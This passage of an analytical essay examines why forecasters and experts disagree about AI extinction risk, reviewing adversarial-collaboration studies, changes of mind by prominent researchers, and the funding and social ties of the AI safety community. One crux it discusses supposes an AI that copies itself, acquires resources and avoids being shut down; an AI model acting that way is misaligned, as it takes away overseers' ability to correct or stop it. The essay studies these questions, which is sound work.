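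Both findings have more innocent explanations. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it far surpasses people has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next two years. A person whose friends are all worried could easily overestimate how worried strangers are without having reasoned badly about AI. And a superforecaster who gives extinction a 0.38% chance is as safe from embarrassment as a specialist who gives it 3%, so any explanation based on that safety applies to both sides.

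### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI. He thought that even a clever person could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics. The institute's next study partly tested that complaint. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The collaboration lasted eight weeks, in April and May 2023, and dealt only with AI.

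The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the tournament. All had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and had defended their view well. To find the eleven "concerned" participants, the researchers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. They wanted people who would probably put the risk above 10% and could argue clearly for that view. Many of the recommendations came from the effective altruism movement.

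We therefore can't infer from the concerned group how a typical AI researcher would respond to questioning. The sceptics weren't typical either, because the study excluded any superforecaster whom the tournament had persuaded to go above 1%. This meant it tested the arguments on people who had already resisted them once.

The researchers gave the sceptics a reading list that began with *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views before looking for the source of their disagreement. Moderators started discussions on an online forum and stepped in when people became combative. The median sceptic spent 80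 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study used a narrower definition than usual, covering only extinction or a collapse that would leave humanity very poor or with a tiny population for at least a million years.

| Estimate | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
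|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end. On the log-odds scale, the gap between the two medians shrank by about 8%.

Even that overstates how much people persuaded one another. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited the political reaction to AI. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and governments and the public had begun to take the subject seriously. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more achievable. Another went from 21% to 18% after deciding that the European Union and the United States would probably pass useful regulation. A fourth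 participant had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived, the only reason in the group that clearly resembles an argument about the risk itself. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that humanity survives, which lowers the estimate under the study's definition but doesn't make the future look any better. The sixth gave no reason.

Five of the sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. A sixth estimate rose only because the sceptic had mistyped the original. The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly, while their mean fell.

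### What the sceptics already understood

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, during the project and in surveys afterwards. This tests understanding more directly than the vocabulary questions in Field's survey, and 80 hours of study is far more than Field's readers spent on a short excerpt. Unfamiliarity with the arguments is therefore a poor explanation for why these eleven sceptics were calm.

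One could object that 80 hours is too little. Karger responded by asking whether anyone would expect agreement after 1,000 hours, and he saw no evidence for it. The objection is more reasonable if it concerns the kind of exposure rather than the amount. Somebody who joins a safety organisation hears the arguments from colleagues she likes and builds her plans around those arguments for years. If that makes her more worried than 80 hours of reading would, it might be because she has learned more or because she has adopted the views of the people around her.

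The study was also unbalanced. The sceptics had a reading list and visiting specialists, and they put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group, for whom the researchers describe no matching course in scepticism. The study therefore gives better evidence about how sceptics respond to arguments for worry than about how concerned people respond to arguments against it.

The two sides were closer on some questions than in their headline figures. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045,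 while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

Those dates reflected general outlooks that 80 hours of reading about AI would hardly change. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the extinction of mammoths and other large mammals after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting, so reading more of them wouldn't change their minds.

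### What would change their minds?

The collaboration's main task was to find cruxes. A crux is usually a point of disagreement that would change somebody's mind if it were settled. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted questions that would have an answer by 2030, and they ranked them by how much the answer should change people's estimates on average, given how likely each answer was. An alien invasion would change nearly everyone's view of the future, but it makes a poor crux because almost nobody expects one.

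Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. Forecasters spent about ten minutes each on the 33 most promising and about an hour each on the best four. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

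An invented example shows why resolving even a good crux narrows a disagreement so little. Suppose Anna puts the risk at 25% and Ben puts it at 0.1%. Anna thinks METR is as likely as not to find these abilities, while Ben thinks the chance is only 1%. If METR finds them, Anna goes up to 30% and Ben to 1%. If it doesn't, Anna goes down to 20% and Ben stays at about 0.1%. They remain far apart either way, and finding the abilities widens the gap from about 25 percentage points to 29, although Ben's estimate rises tenfold.

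Ben's figures are close to those Karger reported for the sceptics as a group. The sceptics would take such a finding seriously but didn't expect it. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that a single question is unlikely to bring together people who disagree strongly, because if one could, they would probably disagree less already.

The groups were also uncertain about different things, so evidence that mattered a great deal to one could easily leave the other's views unchanged. The questions most likely to change the concerned participants' minds were mostly about whether researchers would make progress on alignment, though a war between major powers also mattered to them. The sceptics wanted to know whether AI would help to create lethal technologies, or show harmful power-seeking in practice and not only in theory.

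Many people could still change their minds by 2030. The 5% is an average based on how likely people thought each answer was, and they may have misjudged those likelihoods. Several surprises could also happen together, and people in the study were not asked how they would respond to a combination. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he had seen no good data on whether people can predict how new information will change their own beliefs.

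Both groups expected to learn a lot from one crux, whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would treat a friend's change of mind as a sign that surprising new evidence had appeared, though they might simply want to agree with their friends. Treating it as a sign of new evidence is sensible if the friend has looked at the evidence and isn't relying on the participant's opinion in the same way.

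### What nine months of news did

In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards, a technology of the decade, are at level 7. Electricity is at 8, agriculture is at 9, and the rise of humans is at 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

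The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's by only 0.07. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, without a persuasion tournament. The two answers were nine months apart, a period of AI news and regular surveys that made the panel think about AI.

Individual answers were fairly stable. About 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The average rose because slightly more people made large revisions upwards than downwards.

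This question was about AI's importance, not its danger. A person might decide that AI is as important as agriculture and also expect it to do as much good. In the same wave, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive.

Specialists also revise their views on timing in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks the forecasts of individuals including Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. During 2025 all three moved their expected dates for artificial general intelligence later, and in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier. The 2025 revisions suggest that they were not only looking for confirmation of a coming catastrophe.

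Following individuals matters because a group's average can change when people join or leave. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, and they may have changed forecasters' minds or brought new, more worried forecasters to the site. When the institute went back to a few of its tournament forecasters in May 2023, most kept the estimates they had given before either product existed.

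### People who switched causes

Many people join the effective altruism movement to work on something other than AI, so changes in their priorities provide a different kind of evidence. In 2019, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys the movement, asked people whether they had changed their main cause since joining. About 42% had. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future, a category that includes AI and other catastrophic risks. Those who moved towards the long-term future made up nearly a quarter of all respondents.

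People who joined the community to buy mosquito nets and now worry about AI did not join because of that worry, so self-selection can't easily explain it. They may have changed their minds because they read good arguments, because people they admired had changed theirs, or because jobs and grants were shifting toward AI. The survey also relied on respondents' memories and missed anyone who had disliked the new priorities and left.

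### Headlines, interviews and lightning

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of harm today, or as a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

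This is good evidence that messages about AI catastrophe can affect public concern. It is weaker evidence about the effect of studying the arguments, since a headline contains hardly any argument, and concern right after reading one may not last until the next day.

In 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, presented the main arguments for catastrophic risk and discussed their objections. When Gates contacted them again about half a year later, around half of those who replied reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% had done something new in their work as a result. These results suggest that the interviews were more persuasive than Field's shorter reading experiment. But there was no comparison group, the researchers were describing their own beliefs to the person who had tried to influence them, and the lasting effects may have been small.

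People's estimates can also change when their opinions do not, as the example of death by lightning suggested. Karger's team surveyed several hundred members of the public and found that a list of rare events and their odds, with no argument about AI, lowered the median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

In a follow-up, the team removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. They apparently meant that extinction was very unlikely and had no particular figure in mind. Any experiment on AI risk should therefore ask about probabilities and also about beliefs or decisions, such as whether a person would support a law or change jobs, and should ask again months later.

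### Hinton and Bengio

The best-known changes of mind are those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both became publicly alarmed in the first half of 2023. They had spent decades developing neural networks, the kind of system behind today's AI, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for that work.

Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely. He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but he no longer did. For much of his career he had tried to make neural networks work more like brains, assuming this would improve them. He came to suspect digital systems already had a better way of learning than brains do. A large language model had far fewer connections than a human brain but stored far more knowledge. Many copies of a model could also learn different things at the same time and share everything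 they learned, while people can share knowledge only slowly, by talking.

Bengio had known the arguments for years from Stuart Russell's work and from worried students, but had not taken them very seriously because human-level AI seemed distant. Because of ChatGPT, he came to think human-level AI might be between five and twenty years away. He has also written that he was reluctant to believe his life's work could be dangerous, and that thinking of his children and grandson helped him overcome this.

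Selection does not easily explain why either man became worried, since both entered AI long before they worried about it and had good reasons not to start. Technical familiarity alone had not alarmed them either, as both had been leading experts for decades while remaining calm. They became worried when they changed their estimates of how soon machines might surpass people. Their expertise carries real weight on that question, but less on whether governments will respond in time or whether a very capable AI would want to harm anyone.

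Even so, conversions like these are weak evidence about how experts in general respond, because we hear only about the researchers who become alarmed. If 20 of 1,000 senior researchers became alarmed in a given year and 20 others stopped worrying, newspapers would interview the most famous of the first group and none of the second. An outsider would conclude that experts were becoming more worried, even though the number of worried researchers hadn't changed.

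The three Turing Award winners are a slightly fairer sample, because the judges chose them before any of them had sounded an alarm. Two later became alarmed, while LeCun, who had a similar career and saw the same news, continued to dismiss the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. Three people who have known one another for decades are too few to settle the question, but they show that technical mastery does not lead everyone to the same conclusion.

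### Arguments, events or peers?

Events seem to change people's minds more than arguments do, judging by the reasons people give. Hinton and Bengio cited what the new models could do, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the collaboration cited politics. But people may prefer to give such reasons because it is more comfortable to say they noticed a change in the world than to say they lost an argument or followed a friend.

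The effect of events also depends on how people interpret them. In the same few months of 2023, the new language models alarmed Hinton and Bengio, the public reaction to those models reassured several of the concerned participants, and most of the tournament forecasters whom the institute contacted again did not change their views. Bengio could see what ChatGPT might mean partly because he had encountered the arguments years before, though they had little effect on him then. A study that measured his concern a week after he first read Russell would have missed this later effect.

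The influence of peers is harder to see because few people volunteer it as a reason, but Alexander did. Before the tournament he had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. The sceptics' arguments did not impress him, but he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25% because so many capable people had given low ones. Hinton similarly said in 2024 that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he usually gave 10% to 20% because other people he respected were less worried. Both men lowered their estimates because of other people's opinions, not their arguments. Someone whose respected friends all put the risk at 50% could become more worried in the same way.

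## How closely connected is the AI safety community?

If people move their estimates of AI risk towards those of the people they respect, it matters whom they spend time with. AI safety specialists often share funders, offices, forums and friends. Insularity is the degree to which members of a group work with, cite, fund and listen to one another rather than outsiders. A group can be insular in some of these ways and open in others, so each kind of tie needs its own evidence. For the AI safety community, the evidence is strong on funding and jobs but surprisingly weak on research.

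### How the community formed

People worried about the dangers of AI before there was an AI safety community. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, as Wang (2024) recounts in *Contesting AI Safety*. Such warnings remained speculative until the 2000s, when, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a few writers began to analyse the problem more rigorously, using decision theory and probability.

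One of these writers was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute turned to AI risk around 2005. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that many of today's leading safety researchers joined the field partly because of Yudkowsky's essays or his Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Effective altruism began a few years later among young philosophers at British universities, and its members gradually turned towards AI.

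Stuart Russell, the textbook author, made AI risk a more respectable subject among computer scientists. He spoke about it on a conference panel in 2013, a year before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out. He then wrote an article with Stephen Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark, which *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, describes as the first loud public warning.

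*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a July 2026 history built on a table of 323 dated events, traces the involvement of the field's first big donor, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), to a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical safety research rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, although $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI. It also gave $5.6 million to Russell's new centre at Berkeley and $55 million to found a policy centre at Georgetown University.

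People who wanted to make advanced AI safe took jobs at the companies building it. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. New non-profits, including METR and Apollo Research, began testing companies' models for dangerous abilities, and in 2023 the British and American governments set up institutes to do similar work. The oldest institutions declined as the field grew. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave up most of its research to work on communications and policy.

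### How many people, and who pays them?

About 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from roughly 400 in 2022. Just over half did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, advocacy or forecasting. These rough figures leave out several Chinese groups and university researchers who study safety without belonging to a safety organisation. They include the European Union's AI Office and the AI Now Institute, a research centre known for its work on the present-day harms of AI, neither of which grew out of effective altruism or the rationalist movement.

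The field is still small enough for its leaders to know one another, but that may not last. Its training fellowships could produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Applications to MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. MATS says 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Such programmes bring in outsiders, but they also give each year's intake the same mentors and contacts.

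Hiring also selects for people who are worried about AI risk, even if applicants don't select themselves. For jobs such as running a training programme, employers usually want someone who already knows the field and shares its aims, so they tend to hire from inside the community. A talented organiser who thinks the risk is 0.1% may apply and lose the job to someone who thinks it is 20%.

The largest funders in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* are a mixture of philanthropies and governments:

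| Funder | Type | Recorded AI safety funding |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Philanthropy | $304.5 million, up to 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | About $159 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Philanthropy | $144 million |
| ARIA, a British research agency | Government | $74 million |
| Future of Life Institute | Philanthropy | $39 million |
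| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government | $36.5 million |
| US National Science Foundation | Government | $20 million |

Over the whole period, the four largest philanthropic funders gave about $506 million, more than the roughly $339 million from the government programmes that the history lists. The history concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That may be true of recent years, but the history has no annual totals for Open Philanthropy after 2024. Transformer reports that this one funder has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

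Some of the government money is also connected to the community. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who has studied the field, told the philosophy podcast Overthink in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the community's philanthropies had helped create $20 million grant pools at the National Science Foundation. The table would list a university scientist who won one of those grants as government-funded. Still, researchers can seek money from several sources in 2026, whereas in 2016 nearly every source traced back to the same few donors.

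### An epistemic community

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University published the main academic study of the network, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, in the journal First Monday in 2024. They call the network an "epistemic community", meaning a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The term is neutral, since it would also fit many groups of medical researchers.

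*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (Ahmed, 2023) describes the AI safety community using the movement's founding texts and a list of the research, fellowships, institutions and community-building that its funders supported. The research team began in spring 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, which gave away money for most of 2022 and collapsed with his company that November.

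The paper examines four activities through which the community recruits people and passes on ideas. A Princeton CITP summary lists them as online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

The AI safety community recruits mostly through online community-building. Newcomers tend to read the same few books, including Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. For example, a student reads *Superintelligence*, looks for people to discuss it with, and finds LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. The careers charity 80,000 Hours then helps her find a job at an AI company or a non-profit. By the time she starts work, she has probably learned the arguments, the vocabulary and the names of her future colleagues from overlapping sources.

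Forecasting creates a sense of urgency. Organisations hire forecasters to predict, for example, when a model will reach a certain score on a test. If a model reaches that score sooner than predicted, some people in the field take this as a sign that AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and that safety research needs more money. Forecasts can also be unwelcome, as the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk were.

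Research papers turn a general fear into problems that a computer scientist can work on, such as detecting when a larger model develops an unexpected ability. This probably makes the field easier to join, because people can find these problems interesting without accepting any philosophy about the far future. Prize competitions, some offering as much as $1 million in total, reach further. Organisers increasingly run them at mainstream computer science conferences, where they attract people who would never visit the forums.

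Ahmed found that a growing number of people entering AI safety had no connection to effective altruism. But she argues that they still have to pass through institutions that the older community shaped. A physicist who takes up AI safety because of a news story may be taught by a MATS mentor, publish on LessWrong and live on a grant from Coefficient Giving.

The study is a good guide to how these institutions are connected, but it doesn't measure how closed they are. Because the team started with one funder's grants, it was bound to find people who share a funder and to miss safety researchers who never applied. The team also didn't compare AI safety with another young field, such as early climate science or genetics, where researchers presumably also read the same books and competed for the same grants.

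Ahmed is also a critic of the field and has worked at the AI Now Institute. In her 2023 essay, she describes the worry as one about a future hundreds of years away, whereas safety leaders polled in 2026 typically expected AI to be able to do most jobs within a decade. Her description of the institutions is more reliable, because people sympathetic to the field describe them in much the same way. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for safety researchers, accepts the study's finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It recommends that researchers disclose more so that outsiders can check their claims.

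### Who writes papers with whom?

AI ethics, a field close to AI safety, studies harms such as discrimination by hiring software and wrongful arrests after face recognition errors. Researchers in the two fields often accuse each other of worrying about the wrong things. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how far apart the fields are by looking at who writes papers with whom.

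Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to check whether each matching paper was about safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. For the network of authors, they kept the 4,564 people with at least two papers and linked any two who had written one together.

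Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of links that join two people in the same camp. That share was 83.1%, but it would have been about 51% if authors had paired up without regard to camp. Of the links that involved a safety author, 73.5% were to another safety author. The figure for ethics authors was 68.2%, so AI ethics is nearly as closed as AI safety.

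Roytburg and Miller tested whether chance could explain the pattern. They kept the network as it was, randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors, and counted the same-camp links again. The real network had far more homophily than chance alone tended to produce over a thousand such shuffles.

The test rules out luck, but it doesn't account for a bias in the labels. An author's label depends on the terms in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. If two researchers write a paper together about reward hacking, that paper links them and also pushes both towards the safety label. Some of the 83.1% therefore results from the method itself. Shuffling the labels removes this overlap, so the test can't measure how large it is. A better test would label each person in a pair using only the papers they wrote without the other.

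The camps are also less separate than the study's wording suggests. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on one field. But somebody who writes only pure safety papers can't share a paper with somebody who writes only pure ethics papers, because the paper would have to be both. The links between camps must therefore involve people who work in both fields, and the analysis seems to have put these people in whichever camp they leaned towards. Such people are common, as about 51% of authors in the network had used terms from both lists.

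Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between a safety author and an ethics author. (The abstract gives this as 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.) When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the structure of the network, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

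The number of steps between authors gives similarly mixed results. An author is one step from her co-authors, two steps from their co-authors, and so on. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors. On average, an ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety author than of another randomly chosen ethics author.

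This study is hard to apply to the AI safety community, mainly because its "safety" category is much broader than that community's work. The search terms include "testing", "validation" and "human feedback". The study found 9,634 authors who had used only safety terms, about sixteen times the number of full-time technical researchers at safety organisations. Most of these authors probably have no tie to the community. The study also left out preprints and forum posts, where the community publishes much of its work. It shows a real division between two literatures, but it doesn't measure how often someone at Redwood Research or METR works with an ordinary machine learning professor.

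### Shared funders, offices and forums

Transformer's article describes the community's inner circle more directly, from interviews with people in and around it. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving, the most prominent funder it covers, is also Transformer's main funder. The article is largely critical, even though this funding might have made its writer gentler, and people rarely criticise their own funder's network without a reason.

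METR's history shows how these ties accumulate. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's AI testing body. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and another grant-maker with links to effective altruism. None of this implies misconduct, and the people Transformer interviewed generally thought that everyone was acting in good faith. But when a funder, an evaluator and a government official express the same view, they may have known one another for years.

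Many AI safety funders and researchers work in the same few offices, mainly in London, Berkeley and San Francisco, and some live with or date people from the same circle. Couples are common in university departments too. AI safety is more unusual in that a researcher's friends may include both the person who decides on their grant and an employee of the company they are supposed to be checking.

Familiarity also affects hiring. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research group, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. He is probably right, and a new group with little money has good reason to save time. But if every group does the same, capable strangers have to get to know people before anyone reads their applications properly.

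Anyone can write on the forum LessWrong, but the AI Alignment Forum admits only people who have earned significant trust from existing members. Its moderators suggest first posting a lot of excellent work on LessWrong, and say that having a job in AI alignment is not enough. Academic journals also reject most submissions, but an editor can send a stranger's paper to reviewers without first asking whether the community trusts that person.

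Much of the research appears on these forums or as preprints, without formal peer review. Preprints are normal throughout machine learning, and many researchers have read a conference's important papers months before it opens. But few people outside the community see the forum posts. Commenters on LessWrong can be quick, detailed and tough, but most of them already find the subject important. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering methods published in the field years ago, which is the kind of mistake an outside reviewer would catch.

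### Why members say they work this way

The oldest explanation members give for their close connections is that academics ignored them. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics regarded the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compares academics' suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. *Diary of a Doomer* describes how critics dismissed the arguments for AI risk as mere philosophy. It makes sense for researchers to start their own institutes if university departments won't hire them and reviewers won't take their questions seriously.

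That history may also have made the early community unusually worried. In the selection model, a higher threshold for entry produces a more worried group, and few people would have risked an academic career in 2010 for a danger they put at 1%. Joining is now less risky. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and some of them may come for the interesting problems or the salaries. If the model is right, recent recruits should be less worried on average than the founders were when they joined.

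The second explanation is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when new models appear constantly. People who expect AI to surpass humans within a few years have an even stronger reason to skip the wait. But that reason depends on their forecast, which outside reviewers might question. A researcher who underestimates how much time remains will also be wrong about whether there is time to have her work checked.

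Members also point to a lack of other funders. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so non-profits turned to donors who already feared advanced AI. Effective altruists supply a small part of the world's spending on global health, but they dominate AI safety because they entered the field early. This explanation is weaker now than it was before 2023.

When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. More funding would not remove the first of these reasons, which universities did not cause.

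### How far has concern spread, and is the spread independent?

By 2026, interest in AI safety extended far beyond 1,100 people. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 351 safety preprints in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on common definitions of such risks. The AI Impacts surveys showed that many machine learning researchers also take the possibility of extinction seriously.

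More safety research doesn't necessarily mean more fear, though. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, developed partly as safety research but is now a standard way to make chatbots useful. Preprints about it and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and most of the researchers presumably wanted better chatbots. Safety preprints more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, but the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment in those surveys rose only slightly between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

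The word "safety" also covers different worries. Wang calls it a boundary object, a term loose enough for groups to cooperate around it without agreeing on what it means. In the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a safe system was one that didn't discriminate or cause other unintended harm. In SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, safety meant preventing mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and has since paid more attention to cyberattacks. A politician may therefore support all of these without ever having worried about losing control of AI.

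Some people who share the community's main worry reached it without the community's help. Wiener wrote about it forty years before Yudkowsky founded his institute. Russell was already an established professor when he began to speak out, and his centre received its grant from Open Philanthropy about three years later. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose careers did not depend on effective altruism, became alarmed mainly because of new models, although Bengio already knew the arguments.

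Governments are a more doubtful case. They set up their institutes soon after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, and they would probably have acted anyway. But when officials needed people who had already thought about catastrophic risk, most of the candidates came from one small field. Ahmed also notes that the community has its own think tanks and polling organisations, which supply politicians and journalists with arguments and figures on how many people are worried. An official might therefore agree with a safety researcher because they had read that researcher's report.

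Public unease about AI seems to have grown more independently of the safety community. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a technical community that raised the alarm about extinction before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's anxiety and anger about AI into political action. People who have lost work to a chatbot, or whose town is fighting a data centre, can dislike AI without ever reading LessWrong. Because their anger comes from these experiences, it is not much evidence that AI might cause human extinction.

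The spread of concern about AI has depended less on the AI safety community's social ties and money than on its arguments. Many worried scientists in 2026 have never taken a grant from Coefficient Giving or lived in Berkeley, so friendship and funding can't explain their views. It is much harder to say how many would have worried if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had never written about AI. Surveys could partly answer this by asking researchers where they first met the arguments, and whether they have ever worked for, received a grant from or taken a course run by an organisation in the community.

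## How does a close community come to share assumptions, and can it correct them?

People who read the same authors can end up with the same assumptions even if they never share a grant or an office. Social scientists and philosophers have described several ways a group can come to agree more closely than its evidence justifies. These can happen without anyone being stupid or dishonest, and they occur in ordinary sciences too. Members of the AI safety community say that some of them occur in their community, but hardly anyone has tried to measure them.

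### Deference to a few respected people

Everyone relies on other people's judgment because nobody can check everything. The philosopher John Hardwig illustrated this in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) with a physics paper that had 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. This reliance becomes a problem when people treat a borrowed opinion as an independent one. In "Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles", C. Thi Nguyen imagines a guru named Jane whose followers repeat whatever she tells them. Hearing a claim from fifty of her followers gives us no more reason to believe it than hearing it once from Jane.

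The best evidence about deference in AI safety comes from *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which summarises 17 interviews with specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Four of them thought that too many people in the field adopted the views of a few leaders, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano. One of the four, Alex Turner, complained of "hero worship", and another, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realising it. More of the 17 may agree, since the interviewer counted only people who raised the subject. But these are the interviewees' impressions of other people, and nobody has tested how far newcomers' estimates move when they learn what a leader thinks.

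The leaders also disagree with one another. Yudkowsky and Christiano have argued in public for years about how suddenly AI will become dangerous and whether existing methods can make it safe, so a newcomer who wants to defer has to choose between them. Deference therefore can't easily explain why safety leaders' estimates vary so widely, though it might help explain why none of those polled in 2026 gave an estimate below 5%.

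Members have debated this on the Effective Altruism Forum. In "In defence of epistemic modesty" (2017), Gregory Lewis argued that people should usually adopt the view that the relevant experts hold, even when their own reasoning leads to a different one. In "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates" (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that the community gave Yudkowsky's estimates too much weight. Some members now try to separate their own impression from the estimate they reach after considering what others think. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked participants for their own impressions.

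### Information cascades

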